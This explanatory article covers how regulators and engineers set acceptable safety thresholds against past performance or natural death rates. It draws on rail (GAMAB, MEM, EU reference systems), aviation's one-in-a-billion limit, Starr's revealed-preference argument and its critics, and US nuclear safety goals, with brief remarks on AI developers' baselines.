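# Setting acceptable safety thresholds against past performance or natural rates

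## What is a safety baseline?

A safety baseline is the level of risk that people compare a new product or activity against to decide whether it is safe enough. It is often the safety record of earlier products, but it can also be the rate at which the same harm happens anyway, for example from disease, or the performance of the people whose work a machine takes over. The choice of baseline can determine whether a product is judged safe enough. Regulators of railways, aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines have long used such comparisons, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to decide whether to release a model.

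In an invented example, a manufacturer offers a new infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set speed. The pump gives a wrong dose 4 times per million hours of use. The manufacturer's previous pump did so 6 times, so the new one is a clear improvement. But the average for all pumps that hospitals used over the past ten years is 3, which makes the new pump a third worse than average.

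The accident rate for commercial aircraft in 2025 was better than one baseline and worse than another. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reported 1.32 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.42 in 2024 and an average of 1.27 for 2021–2025 (IATA, 2026). Both differences are too small to mean much. There were 51 accidents in 2025, and if accidents happen independently of each other, chance alone could easily have made it 44 or 58, which would put the rate anywhere from 1.14 to 1.50. Whether airlines met a strict limit set at either baseline would therefore have depended on luck.

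### Rates and counts

Engineers usually express the risk of a single kind of harm as a rate, r = N / E, where N is the number of harmful events and E is the exposure, the amount of use in which those events could have happened. The exposure unit might be a flight hour, a mile, a year of one person's life, or a task that an AI agent carries out.

It follows that N = r × E, so at a constant rate accidents grow in proportion to use. Suppose hospitals ran the old pump for 10 million hours a year and had 60 wrong doses. The new pump is cheap, so they run it for 25 million hours and have 100 wrong doses a year, although each hour of use is a third safer than before. The manufacturer would have had to cut the rate to 2.4 per million hours to keep the number at 60.

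In the early 1990s, the aviation industry worried that growing traffic would bring more accidents even if the accident rate fell. Weener (1992), a chief engineer at Boeing, wrote in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* that jets had suffered about 1.5 hull losses (aircraft destroyed or not worth repairing) per million flights for fifteen years. He projected five more accidents a year by 2005 even if the rate kept falling gradually. He expected the public to see the higher count as a sign of worsening safety, and he wanted the industry to aim for a level count, which is much harder to achieve than a level rate when traffic is growing. *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation*, a trade press article from ISHN, describes the same concern among American airlines, which expected their flying to double in 15 to 20 years. The accident rate would have had to halve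 to keep the number of accidents level. The rate eventually fell faster than traffic grew. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* reports a 35% fall in the accident rate over two decades in which departures rose by more than 20%, which means roughly a fifth fewer accidents a year.

Accident counts can also make a safety record look better than it is. An older IATA fact sheet lists 54 accidents in 2019 and 34 in 2020, but the pandemic had cut the number of flights from 46.8 million to 22.2 million, and the accident rate rose from 1.15 to 1.53 per million flights.

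A passenger who wants to know how dangerous the next flight is needs the rate, but a government that wants to know how much harm it has to deal with needs the count, as well as what the extra use replaced. If the additional 15 million hours on the new pump replaced nurses adjusting drips by hand, with, say, 10 errors per million hours, then wrong doses in those hours fell from 150 to 60.

The unit of exposure can also change the result of a safety comparison. Weener found that two-thirds of hull losses happened during take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing, which together take up six minutes of a typical 100-minute flight. An airline with ten-hour routes will therefore look far safer per flight hour than an airline with one-hour routes, even if its take-offs and landings are just as dangerous. The choice of which harm to measure can change the result too. In 2025 the accident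 rate fell, while what IATA calls fatality risk, a measure of exposure to an accident with no survivors, rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights.

Even what counts as an "accident" changes over time. IATA counts an event as an accident if, among other things, the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's reserve value, whichever is lower, and it has not adjusted the $1 million figure for inflation since 2005. As repair prices rise, milder damage enters the statistics, which makes older years look safer than they were and distorts any baseline taken from twenty years ago.

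### Absolute and relative thresholds

A baseline on its own permits or forbids nothing. For that somebody has to set a threshold, and thresholds are either absolute or relative.

An absolute threshold is a fixed number that does not depend on how safe other products or past years were. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American rule for aircraft that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

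A relative threshold states the limit as a comparison:

r_new ≤ k·b + m

Here r_new is the risk of the new product and b is the baseline, both in the same exposure unit. The multiplier k scales the baseline, so k = 1 leaves it unchanged and k = 0.5 halves it. The margin m is a fixed amount added to this, in the same unit. If m is positive, the new product may be somewhat worse, and if m is negative, it must be better. With k = 1 and m = 0, the formula means "no worse than the baseline", which is roughly the French rail principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). With k = 0, the baseline drops out and m is an absolute threshold.

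The pump, at 4 wrong doses per million hours, passes against its predecessor (b = 6) if k = 1 and m = 0. It fails if the regulator requires half the predecessor's rate, because the limit is then 3. Against the ten-year average (b = 3), it fails at k = 1 and m = 0 but passes if the regulator allows a margin of 1. Readers can therefore learn little about how strict a rule is from the name of its baseline unless they also know k and m.

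A fixed margin also allows a larger relative increase in risk as the baseline falls. A margin of 1 allows 5% more risk when the baseline is 20, but it lets a new product be twice as dangerous once the baseline has fallen to 1. A multiplier of 1.05 allows 5% more risk at any baseline.

An absolute limit may be much looser than a baseline set from past performance. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a worker's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) reports an actual rate of 1 in 12,984 for agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) in 1999/2000. The industry could have become twelve times as deadly and stayed within the limit, whereas a rule of "no worse than last year" would have barred any increase. HSE acknowledged that it had derived the limit from the activities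 that are hardest to control and that most industries do much better.

Absolute numerical limits can also depend on baselines. HSE regards a risk of death of one in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and it defends this limit partly by comparing it with the background risk people already live with, which is about one in a hundred a year averaged over a lifetime.

### Which baselines are possible?

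The table gives one example of each of the main candidates for b.

| Baseline | Example |
|---|---|
| Past average | The mean airline accident rate for 2019–2023, 1.19 per million flights in the older IATA fact sheet |
| Best past record | The lowest rate in those five years, 0.80 in 2023 |
| Worst past record | The highest rate in those five years, 1.53 in 2020 |
| Immediate predecessor | An AI company's own previous model, for its next one |
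| Natural rate | The death rate of the age group that dies least, on which the German rail principle MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) rests |
| Human performance | Crashes per mile among human drivers, for a self-driving car |
| A competitor's product | A rival AI company's model that is already on the market |
| The world without the product | The chance that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon without help from the AI model |

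In the airline series, the choice of baseline determines whether 2022 passes. Its rate of 1.30 accidents per million flights fails against the average, the best year and the previous year (1.17 in 2021), and passes only against the worst year. The average also depends on how it is calculated. The fact sheet's 1.19 matches the mean of the five yearly rates, which gives 2020 the same weight as the other years despite its much lower traffic. Dividing all 190 accidents by all 164.7 million flights gives 1.15.

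Some baselines are also harder to know than others. An accident record can be checked, but once a product is on sale, nobody can observe the world without it, so analysts have to estimate that baseline. AI developers often make this second kind of comparison when they assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds relative to a stated baseline.

### Judging risk without a baseline

Two common methods use the cost of making the product safer and, on their face, do not need a baseline.

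Cost-benefit analysis measures both harm and expense in money. *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) describes how the signalling department of the Swiss Federal Railways does this. The engineers multiply how often an accident would happen by how many people it would kill, then convert the result into money using the sum society is willing to pay to prevent one death. They then apply a weight of 0.8 times the square root of the number of deaths, because the public minds one large accident more than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. Each death in an accident that kills 100 people therefore counts eight times. A safety measure is worth buying if the monetary value of the risk it removes exceeds its yearly cost.

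ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") gives safety more weight in this calculation. Under the British version, whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. Suppose a railway warning system costs 400,000 francs a year and prevents one death every ten years, and society will pay 2 million francs to prevent a death. Leaving aside the weighting for large accidents, the benefit is 200,000 francs a year, so the system fails a plain cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the railway must still buy it unless a cost of twice the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. British law sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, so it has to be argued case by case.

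Taken alone, neither method limits the risk to any one person, so almost any risk can be accepted if the benefits are large enough or the remedies expensive enough. HSE therefore applies ALARP between two absolute limits. If the annual risk of death is above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, or 1 in 1,000 for workers, HSE rules out the activity in all but exceptional cases, whatever its benefits. Below one in a million a year, it does not usually ask for further reductions. For risks between these limits, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards such as chemical works, calls for a case-specific ALARP demonstration in proportion to the level of risk. The Swiss engineers follow a similar order. They first check that no regular passenger faces more than a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year, and no train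 driver more than 1 in 10,000, and only then consider costs.

It is debatable whether ALARP avoids using a baseline. HSE starts by expecting a company to at least match authoritative good practice, whatever the specific risk estimates. Good practice describes what careful firms already do, so ALARP still compares the company with others, but on precautions rather than accident rates.

The European Commission's draft AI Act would have required providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objects that a vaguely defined "state of the art" would in practice determine how much risk society has to bear, and recommends ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) because it brings the weighing of costs and benefits into the open. The point about openness is fair, but the recommendation assumes that someone can estimate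 the costs and benefits. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to the most capable AI systems, because uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure.

### Who chooses the baseline?

In the older safety industries, the company that sells the product mostly doesn't make the choice. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Since 2009, EU law has required anyone who makes a significant change to a railway system to follow codes of practice, compare the new system with an equivalent existing one, or, where neither is adequate, estimate the risk explicitly. A standards body supplies much of the detail through the European rail standard EN 50126, which includes GAMAB, MEM and ALARP. Countries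 still differ in who decides. Bianco and colleagues report that the regulator sets tolerable risk in Britain, Italy has a ministerial decree for tunnels, and Swiss law lets railway companies choose their own method.

Regulators did not always publish the levels of risk they considered tolerable. HSE traces its guidelines on nuclear risk to Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the Sizewell B power station inquiry. Layfield recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Public opinion can also lead to tighter regulation of activities with a good safety record. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing providers of adventure activities, although HSE acknowledges that the historic risk of death was low.

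AI developers usually choose their own baselines, and they have chosen different ones. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, though they want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds in the meantime. The pump example shows one reason to prefer regulators. A manufacturer free to pick its own baseline would advertise the improvement on its previous model, and the hospitals might never hear about the ten-year average.

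## How are safety limits derived from past performance?

Rail and aviation regulators both derive safety limits from past performance. In rail, engineers compare a new system with one already in use, so the limit changes when the comparison system changes. In aviation, regulators took a historical accident rate, divided it among the failures that could destroy an aircraft, and kept the resulting number fixed. Both methods assume that past risks were tolerable, an assumption that the engineer Chauncey Starr defended in 1969 and a group of psychologists criticized in 1978.

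### GAMAB in French law

GAMAB has legal force in France for metros, tramways and secondary railways, where the law now calls it GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "globally at least equivalent"). A decree of March 2017 requires anyone who builds or modifies such a system to keep overall safety for passengers, staff and third parties at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of systems providing comparable services. They must also take account of operating experience and changes in good engineering practice. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to do this.

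"Globally" means that a strength in one part of the system can make up for a weakness in another. A tram with weaker brakes might run at a lower speed. But STRMTG does not let a builder offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, collisions and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians. It rules this out because collective accidents are severe and the public is averse to them.

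Suppose an existing tramway has 0.2 deaths per 10 million kilometres from collective accidents and 2.0 from individual ones. A new tramway would have 0.4 and 1.5. The total death rate would fall from 2.2 to 1.9, so the new tramway would pass a simple test of "no worse than the baseline", but it would fail GAMAB because the collective risk would double.

STRMTG also refuses to count the lives a new line saves by drawing people out of their cars. It argues that counting them would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. Road travel is so much more dangerous that almost any tram would pass. That is a good reason not to let tram builders relax their standards. But if a city delays a line for years to make it as safe as an older one, people keep driving in the meantime, and GAMAB does not count the resulting deaths.

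In practice, French engineers first look for relevant good practice, such as technical standards, and show that the new system conforms to it. They compare the new system with an existing one only where no such practice exists, and they can always analyse the risks directly instead. STRMTG considers a purely numerical demonstration inappropriate for a whole transport system because too many factors interact. The European rail standard *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) allows more use of numbers, describing both a qualitative and a quantitative use of GAMAB in a non-binding annex.

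When engineers do compare, the choice of reference system fixes the level of safety they have to reach. STRMTG therefore restricts it:

- The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect, and STRMTG prefers systems that entered service recently.
- It must be of a comparable kind and run under comparable conditions, so builders compare metros with metros and trams with trams.
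- It must be in France or, failing that, in another EU country or one with equivalent rules.
- The builder must identify every difference between the two systems, and every point where the reference falls short of current good practice, and then either fix or justify each one.

A builder may use different references for different subsystems, though STRMTG prefers to keep the number small. Otherwise, a builder could pick the most lenient reference for each subsystem, such as one city's trams for the brakes and another's for the signals.

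According to the guide, a system cannot be permitted to operate just because it matches an unsafe one. This means GAMAB is not sufficient on its own. Someone must first decide that the reference system is safe enough to use as a baseline, and GAMAB offers no method for making that decision.

A new technology may have no reference system. France has extended GAMAB to automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles on a set route. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) normally requires the reference for such a system to be another automated road system with at least two years of good service. The first operators can't meet that condition, so where no technical standard covers a hazard either, they must do a detailed risk analysis.

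### The EU's reference-system route

For mainline railways, the EU has a similar rule with a more formal procedure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a common method for judging the safety of changes to the railway. Its purpose is partly commercial, because differing national ways of demonstrating safety had held back the opening of the rail market. A common method makes it easier for one country to accept another's assessment.

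The company making a change first decides whether the change is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, how hard it would be to monitor or reverse, and what other changes it has recently made to the same system. If the change is significant, the company lists the foreseeable hazards and deals with each through a code of practice, a reference system or an explicit risk estimate. An independent assessor checks the work but may not tell the company which of the three methods to use.

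A reference system has to meet four conditions:

1. It has already proven in use that its level of safety is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the change is taking place.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
3. It runs under similar operational conditions.
4. It runs under similar environmental conditions.

Suppose an operator wants to fit a new door-control system to its commuter trains. The hazards include doors opening while the train is moving and doors trapping a passenger. A similar system has worked well for eight years on another commuter fleet, in the same climate and at similar stations, and would still qualify for approval today. The operator may then treat the risks that the older system covers as acceptable. It adopts the older system's safety requirements, such as a circuit that keeps the train from moving until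 every door has locked.

But the new doors receive their commands by radio, while the old ones used a cable, so the comparison covers only what the two systems share. The operator must show that the doors are at least as safe with the radio link as without it. If it can't, it must add safety measures for the link and justify them through a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate.

The existing system must be one that "would still qualify for approval". An old signalling system may have a spotless record, perhaps because it runs on a quiet line where few trains could have collided, but if it doesn't meet current rules, a company can't use it to justify a copy. American medical device law relies on a similar comparison with an already accepted product, called the predicate.

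The regulation still doesn't specify how safe a reference system must be in numerical terms. In *Is it safe enough?*, rail safety consultant Jan van Veen (2014) points out that the method covers only changes to existing systems: "The premise is that the current situation is safe." He thinks this is true of Western European railways, because serious accidents there are very rare, but he doubts that it will automatically stay true as rail systems grow more complex.

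### How much can a good record prove?

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, tells companies in its 2018 guidance, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, to calculate the failure rate that a reference system has achieved in service. They need the number of unsafe failures, the number of units in use and the hours each unit runs per day. The achieved rate should be no higher than the rate the original risk assessment predicted. Very rare failures are hard to judge from a service record.

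Suppose 2,000 door controllers run for 18 hours a day, and none fails unsafely in two years. Together they have run for about 26 million hours. A common statistical rule of thumb is that after T hours without a failure, the true failure rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3/T. Here the limit is about 1.1 failures per 10 million hours. For failures that could kill many people, European rail rules use a much stricter design target of one per billion hours. To support that figure from service history alone, the same 2,000 controllers would have to run for about 228 years without an unsafe failure.

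The Office of Rail and Road therefore considers it unlikely that service history alone can prove a system of this kind safe enough. It also wants evidence of sound engineering in the reference system, such as redundancy (spare components that take over when one fails), and the new system must meet the same safety requirements. For the most serious hazards, "at least as good as before" mostly means that engineers have built the new system to the old one's standards. The accident record is much weaker evidence because it shows only that nothing has gone badly wrong so far.

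### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation regulators used past accidents to derive their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, though they apply it as an absolute threshold. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains the derivation in *AMC 25.1309*, its guidance on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes.

Regulators started from historical evidence that serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours. About 10% of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, such as its controls or electrical power, so system failures caused about one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. Regulators thought it reasonable that a new design should do no worse.

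This limit on its own would have been awkward to use, because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed all its systems together. Regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 "failure conditions" that could be catastrophic. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as losing all control of pitch, whatever faults produce it. They divided the permitted risk equally among the 100:

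10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The engineers responsible for the landing gear can now check their own failure conditions without waiting for the engineers who work on the autopilot.

Weener's figures from 1992 work out at 0.9 hull losses per million flight hours, which is of the same order as the first of these numbers, although hull losses and serious accidents are not quite the same.

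The third number, the assumed 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, is a convenience, and EASA's guidance calls it arbitrary. If a complex aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three accidents per 10 million hours, three times the historical rate. The aircraft would meet the limit for each condition but miss the goal of being no worse than the past. Real aircraft do not have every condition at the limit, so the total is normally lower. But the one-in-a-billion limit guarantees that goal only if the guess of 100 is about right or the designers leave some margin.

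In the notation r_new ≤ k·b + m, regulators began with a baseline b of 10⁻⁷ and a multiplier k of 1, then fixed the resulting limit and divided it among possible system failures. The limit has not changed with the accident record since, whereas GAMAB tightens as systems and engineering practice improve. A fixed limit is predictable for manufacturers, who may spend a decade designing an aircraft, but it can become undemanding. IATA's figures for 2025 imply about 39 million flights. If they lasted two hours on average, the original limit of one accident per 10 million hours would allow about eight catastrophic accidents a year from system failures alone, and twice as many if traffic doubled.

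Nobody can verify the limit by flying, either, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers have to calculate the probability from component failure rates and assumptions about how failures combine. EASA's rules therefore also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. Rail regulators ask for evidence of redundancy for much the same reason.

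EU rail regulation also uses the figure of one in a billion. If the failure of a technical system could directly cause a catastrophe, and neither a code of practice nor a reference system covers it, the company need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at or below 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. A 2015 amendment kept this target for accidents that typically kill several people and set a target of 10⁻⁷ for those that typically affect very few people and kill at least one. The Office of Rail and Road explains that these targets apply to electrical and electronic systems, but not to purely mechanical ones or to a country's railway as a whole. The EU sets separate safety targets for national railways.

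The 2013 text also made past performance the standard, with 10⁻⁹ as a default way of meeting it. A country could demand a stricter limit to maintain its existing level of safety, and a company could use a looser one in a particular country if it showed that this would maintain the level there.

Engineers sometimes use the 10⁻⁹ figure with much less care. Van Veen notes that the regulation has no such criterion for non-technical systems and adds that, in his experience, it is often easy to use "10⁻⁹ per X" for them. In aviation, the figure is derived from an accident rate, the share of accidents that systems caused, and an assumed number of failure conditions. A limit for a change to a railway's staffing has no such basis. The aviation record does not support either one in a billion per shift or one in a billion per passenger journey, which are very different levels of risk.

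### Starr's argument from accepted risks

Both derivations turn a past level of risk into a limit, but neither explains why the past level was acceptable. Starr offered an answer in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had arrived, by trial and error, at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies. If so, accident statistics show how much risk people will tolerate for a given benefit, and a regulator can use them to set limits for new technologies such as nuclear power. Economists call this reasoning "revealed preference" because it infers what people want from what they do.

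Starr measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure and benefits in dollars per person per year. For activities that people choose, such as hunting, skiing and private flying, he used what the average participant spent on them. For activities that people don't choose, such as electricity generation, he estimated how much the activity added to a person's income. He then plotted risk against benefit and drew separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities.

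Both curves rose steeply. Starr concluded that the acceptable risk R grows roughly with the third power of the benefit B:

R ≈ c × B³

On this account, people will accept eight times the risk from an activity that brings twice the benefit. The constant c was about 1,000 times larger for voluntary activities than for involuntary ones. People who accept a one-in-a-million chance of death per hour on a ski slope would therefore accept only one in a billion from a power station that brought them the same benefit. Because accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, the power station would have to bring them ten times the benefit of skiing before they accepted the same risk from it.

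If Starr was right, GAMAB has a good justification. A new tram that provides the same service as an old one brings the same benefit, so people who accept the old tram's risk should accept the same risk from the new one. The EU's requirement that a reference system have similar functions would then keep the benefit roughly constant, as well as helping engineers compare similar systems.

The curves are weak evidence. Starr had only a few activities to plot, and he called the relationship crude. Money spent is a bad measure of benefit, since a poor hunter with a cheap rifle may enjoy the sport more than a rich one. The line between voluntary and involuntary risk is also hard to draw. Driving counts as voluntary, but many people have no other way to get to work. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how the analyst handled the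 data.

Regulators also do not treat the factor of 1,000 as a rule. HSE's upper limit for workers is only ten times its limit for the public. This difference is in the same direction as Starr's, but the factor is a hundredth as large.

### Did anyone accept these risks?

The main objection is to Starr's inference that people accept the risks they live with, and better data would not have answered it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues raised it in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), and those three and two co-authors developed it in the book *Acceptable Risk* (1981).

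People can meaningfully accept a risk only if they know about it. Asbestos workers breathed fibres for decades before most of them learned of the danger, and the diseases often appeared twenty years or more after exposure. Wages and accident statistics from those decades therefore don't measure how much cancer risk the workers would have accepted for their pay.

People also need an alternative. *Acceptable Risk* argues that people accept options that carry risks, rather than the risks themselves. A commuter who drives has chosen the car over a two-hour bus journey. She hasn't agreed that the roads are safe enough, and she might gladly pay for a safer car if someone sold one. If a railway opens or safer cars come on the market, the same risk may no longer be acceptable.

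Starr's averages also hide who bears the risk. A coal-fired power station may bring a region large benefits while the people living next to it breathe most of the smoke. The total benefit may seem to outweigh the total risk even if those neighbours would never have agreed to the arrangement. Using the result as a standard for the next power station treats the old distribution of risk as acceptable without justifying it. Fischhoff and colleagues saw this as a conservative bias in the method, since it uses existing social and economic arrangements as a guide for future ones.

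### The 1978 survey

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues thought researchers should also ask people directly. In the 1978 study, they surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. These included bicycles, vaccinations, home appliances, handguns, smoking and nuclear power.

The participants judged each item's total benefit to society and its risk of death. They also said whether the current risk was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer the item should be. If they thought society could tolerate more risk, they said how many times riskier it could become. Finally, they rated the risks on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, how well those exposed understand it, how much control they have, and whether it inspires dread.

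The participants saw little systematic relationship between the activities' current risks and their benefits, and they considered most of the current risks too high. These findings count against Starr's assumption that society has already found the right balance between risk and benefit. If it had, people should generally have been content with current risk levels and seen the riskier activities as more beneficial.

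The results did support Starr's claims, however, once the researchers adjusted each risk to the level that participants called acceptable. Participants would tolerate more risk from more beneficial things, and they held involuntary risks to a stricter standard. But voluntariness was only one of several characteristics that mattered. The nine characteristics fell into two groups. One separated familiar, voluntary and well-understood risks from new, involuntary and poorly understood ones, and the other mainly reflected how likely an accident was to be fatal. Both groups helped to predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

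The survey's seventy-six respondents all belonged to one civic organisation and do not represent a country. They could also ask for more safety without giving anything up, whereas making cars five times safer might make them slower and much more expensive. A defender of Starr could say that when people call driving too dangerous but still drive to work, their behaviour is better evidence of the risk they accept than their stated opinion. Fischhoff and colleagues could reply that driving to work shows only that these people need to get there. Accident statistics and surveys cannot settle this disagreement without evidence about what people would choose if they had a safer alternative and knew its price.

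### What past performance can justify

Even if Fischhoff and colleagues are right about Starr, past performance has practical advantages as a baseline. It can be measured for reasonably common accidents, whereas surveys of acceptable risk collect opinions and risk models rely partly on guesswork. Van Veen warns that when engineers estimate the risks of a completely new system, much of their data consists of educated guesses, and they can identify only the dangers they can imagine. The accident record of a system that has run for years also reflects dangers that nobody imagined.

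A limit based on past performance is also achievable. If one city runs trams at a given level of safety, a manufacturer in another can't easily claim that the level is impossible or ruinously expensive. People can also understand such a limit. A mayor can tell voters that the new trams are at least as safe as the old ones, and voters can hold her to it, whereas she would find it much harder to explain why a risk of one in a million a year is acceptable.

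These are good reasons, but they mostly don't bear on the question Fischhoff and colleagues asked. A regulator can enforce a level of risk that is measured and achievable, but the people exposed may not have agreed to it, and a lower level may have been possible. A standard that is easy to understand can even make matters worse, because "as safe as before" sounds reassuring whether or not the old system was any good.

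The reply works better for GAMAB than for Starr. Starr needed past risks to be acceptable because he wanted to infer from them how much risk a different technology could impose. GAMAB can rest on the weaker claim that replacing a system should not make people less safe. That claim holds even if the old risk was too high, because making a bad situation worse is still wrong. The French version also names staff and third parties alongside passengers, so the comparison at least includes the safety of non-passengers. It requires builders to take account of current engineering practice too, which prevents some old dangers from becoming permanent.

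But a rule against getting worse gives nobody a reason to improve much. If the old trams killed ten people a year and a cheap barrier would have saved five of them, a city could buy identical trams, leave out the barrier and still match its record. Good practice would require the barrier only if other cities had already installed one. ALARP would require it as soon as someone showed it was cheap and effective, whatever the record of the old trams.

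## How are safety limits derived from natural rates?

Some regulators set safety limits by taking an existing death rate and letting a new activity add a small fraction of it, such as a twentieth in German rail practice or a thousandth for American nuclear plants. Physicists have also used natural events as evidence that particle colliders cannot destroy the Earth. A natural rate can show that a new risk is small compared with the risks people already face, but it can't show that people should accept the new risk or what fraction a regulator should allow.

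### A twentieth of a child's risk

The German rail principle MEM starts from the age group that is least likely to die. In rich countries that is children between about 5 and 15, and rail engineers put their death rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. They then assume that everyone uses about 20 technical systems, such as trains, cars and lifts, and give each system an equal share:

2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

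Under the minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) principle, a new railway may expose a regular passenger to a risk of death of at most 1 in 100,000 a year. Starr had also suggested disease as a yardstick for how much risk people accept, but MEM gives designers a numerical limit they can check their designs against.

Basing the limit on children's risk of dying makes it strict. Over a whole lifetime, the average risk is about 1 in 100 a year. If engineers divided that risk among the 20 systems instead, each system could impose fifty times as much risk. A system at the MEM limit raises a ten-year-old's risk of dying by 5%. For a 50-year-old, whose risk might be 3 in 1,000 a year, the increase is about 0.3%.

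The 20 systems are a rough guess, like aviation's 100 failure conditions. If people use 40 systems and each causes deaths at its full allowed rate, the combined death rate could be twice the rate MEM started from.

Accounts of MEM also differ on which deaths the 2 in 10,000 includes. Some engineers count deaths from causes inside the body, mainly disease, as the word "endogenous" suggests. Others leave disease out and count deaths from technology, such as machinery, transport and sports equipment. If the figure covers internal causes, 20 systems at the limit would together add as much to a child's risk of death as those causes already do. If it covers technology, the 20 systems would together only match the risk that technology already poses to children, and MEM would be based on past performance rather than a natural rate.

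To apply MEM, engineers need the risk to one person, but an accident analysis usually gives expected deaths per year for a whole line. Bianco and colleagues describe how the Swiss signalling engineers divide the expected deaths among the line's commuters, who are its heavy users, and separately among its train drivers. If a commuter spends 500 hours a year on trains, the limit of 10⁻⁵ a year allows 2 deaths per 100 million hours of travel. A passenger who rides for only 50 hours a year could face ten times that hourly risk and still be within the limit, so a railway that meets the limit for commuters also meets it for passengers who travel less.

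In the Swiss engineers' experience, passengers are usually within their risk limit, while staff more often exceed theirs, even though the limit for drivers is ten times looser. The engineers also count injuries, treating ten serious or 100 moderate ones as equivalent to one death.

### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people die together. Suppose a line has 100,000 regular riders, each with a 10⁻⁵ risk of dying on it each year, so that on average one rider dies each year. That could mean one death every year, or a tunnel fire that kills 1,000 people once in a thousand years. MEM's basic limit does not distinguish between the two.

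The European rail standard EN 50126 therefore describes a stricter version for accidents with many deaths. The limit stays at 10⁻⁵ for accidents that could kill up to about 100 people and falls as the possible death toll rises beyond that. If it fell in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, for example, the limit for the tunnel fire would be 10⁻⁶, and the fire could happen at most once in 10,000 years.

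The Swiss engineers rely instead on the extra weight they give large accidents, which Bianco and colleagues acknowledge is controversial. A death in a large accident is no worse for the victim than a death in a small one, so extra spending to prevent large accidents may save fewer lives than the same money would elsewhere. But a fire that kills 1,000 people can also overwhelm a city's hospitals and devastate a whole community, and the number of deaths doesn't measure that harm.

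### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical goals for people who live near nuclear power plants. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death they already face from other accidents. Operating a plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. The NRC applies the accident goal to people within about a mile of the plant and the cancer goal to people within ten miles.

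With a background risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year for accidents and 2 in 1,000 for cancer, the goals come to:

- prompt deaths: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per person per year
- cancer deaths: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year

If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, about 200 of them die of cancer each year, and the goal lets the plant cause one more such death every five years.

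The accident risks are background risks, because people face them with or without the plant, but they aren't natural. They come mostly from cars, falls and poisonings, so the goal for reactors depends on how often Americans die in other kinds of accidents. Accidental deaths in the United States rose from about 35 per 100,000 people in the early 1990s to more than 65 in the early 2020s, mainly because of overdoses from drugs such as fentanyl. If the NRC had recalculated the goal every year, the permitted risk from reactors would have nearly doubled as well.

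In practice, engineers mostly work with fixed targets for the reactor itself, such as no more than one accident with severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation. They can estimate the frequency of such accidents more easily than deaths among people living nearby, and the targets don't change with overdose statistics.

The NRC also set a qualitative goal that a plant's risks to society should be comparable to or lower than those of other viable ways of generating electricity. The baseline for this goal is the plant's possible replacements, rather than the car crashes and cancers that would happen anyway, which are the baseline for the 0.1% goals.

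### Natural background radiation

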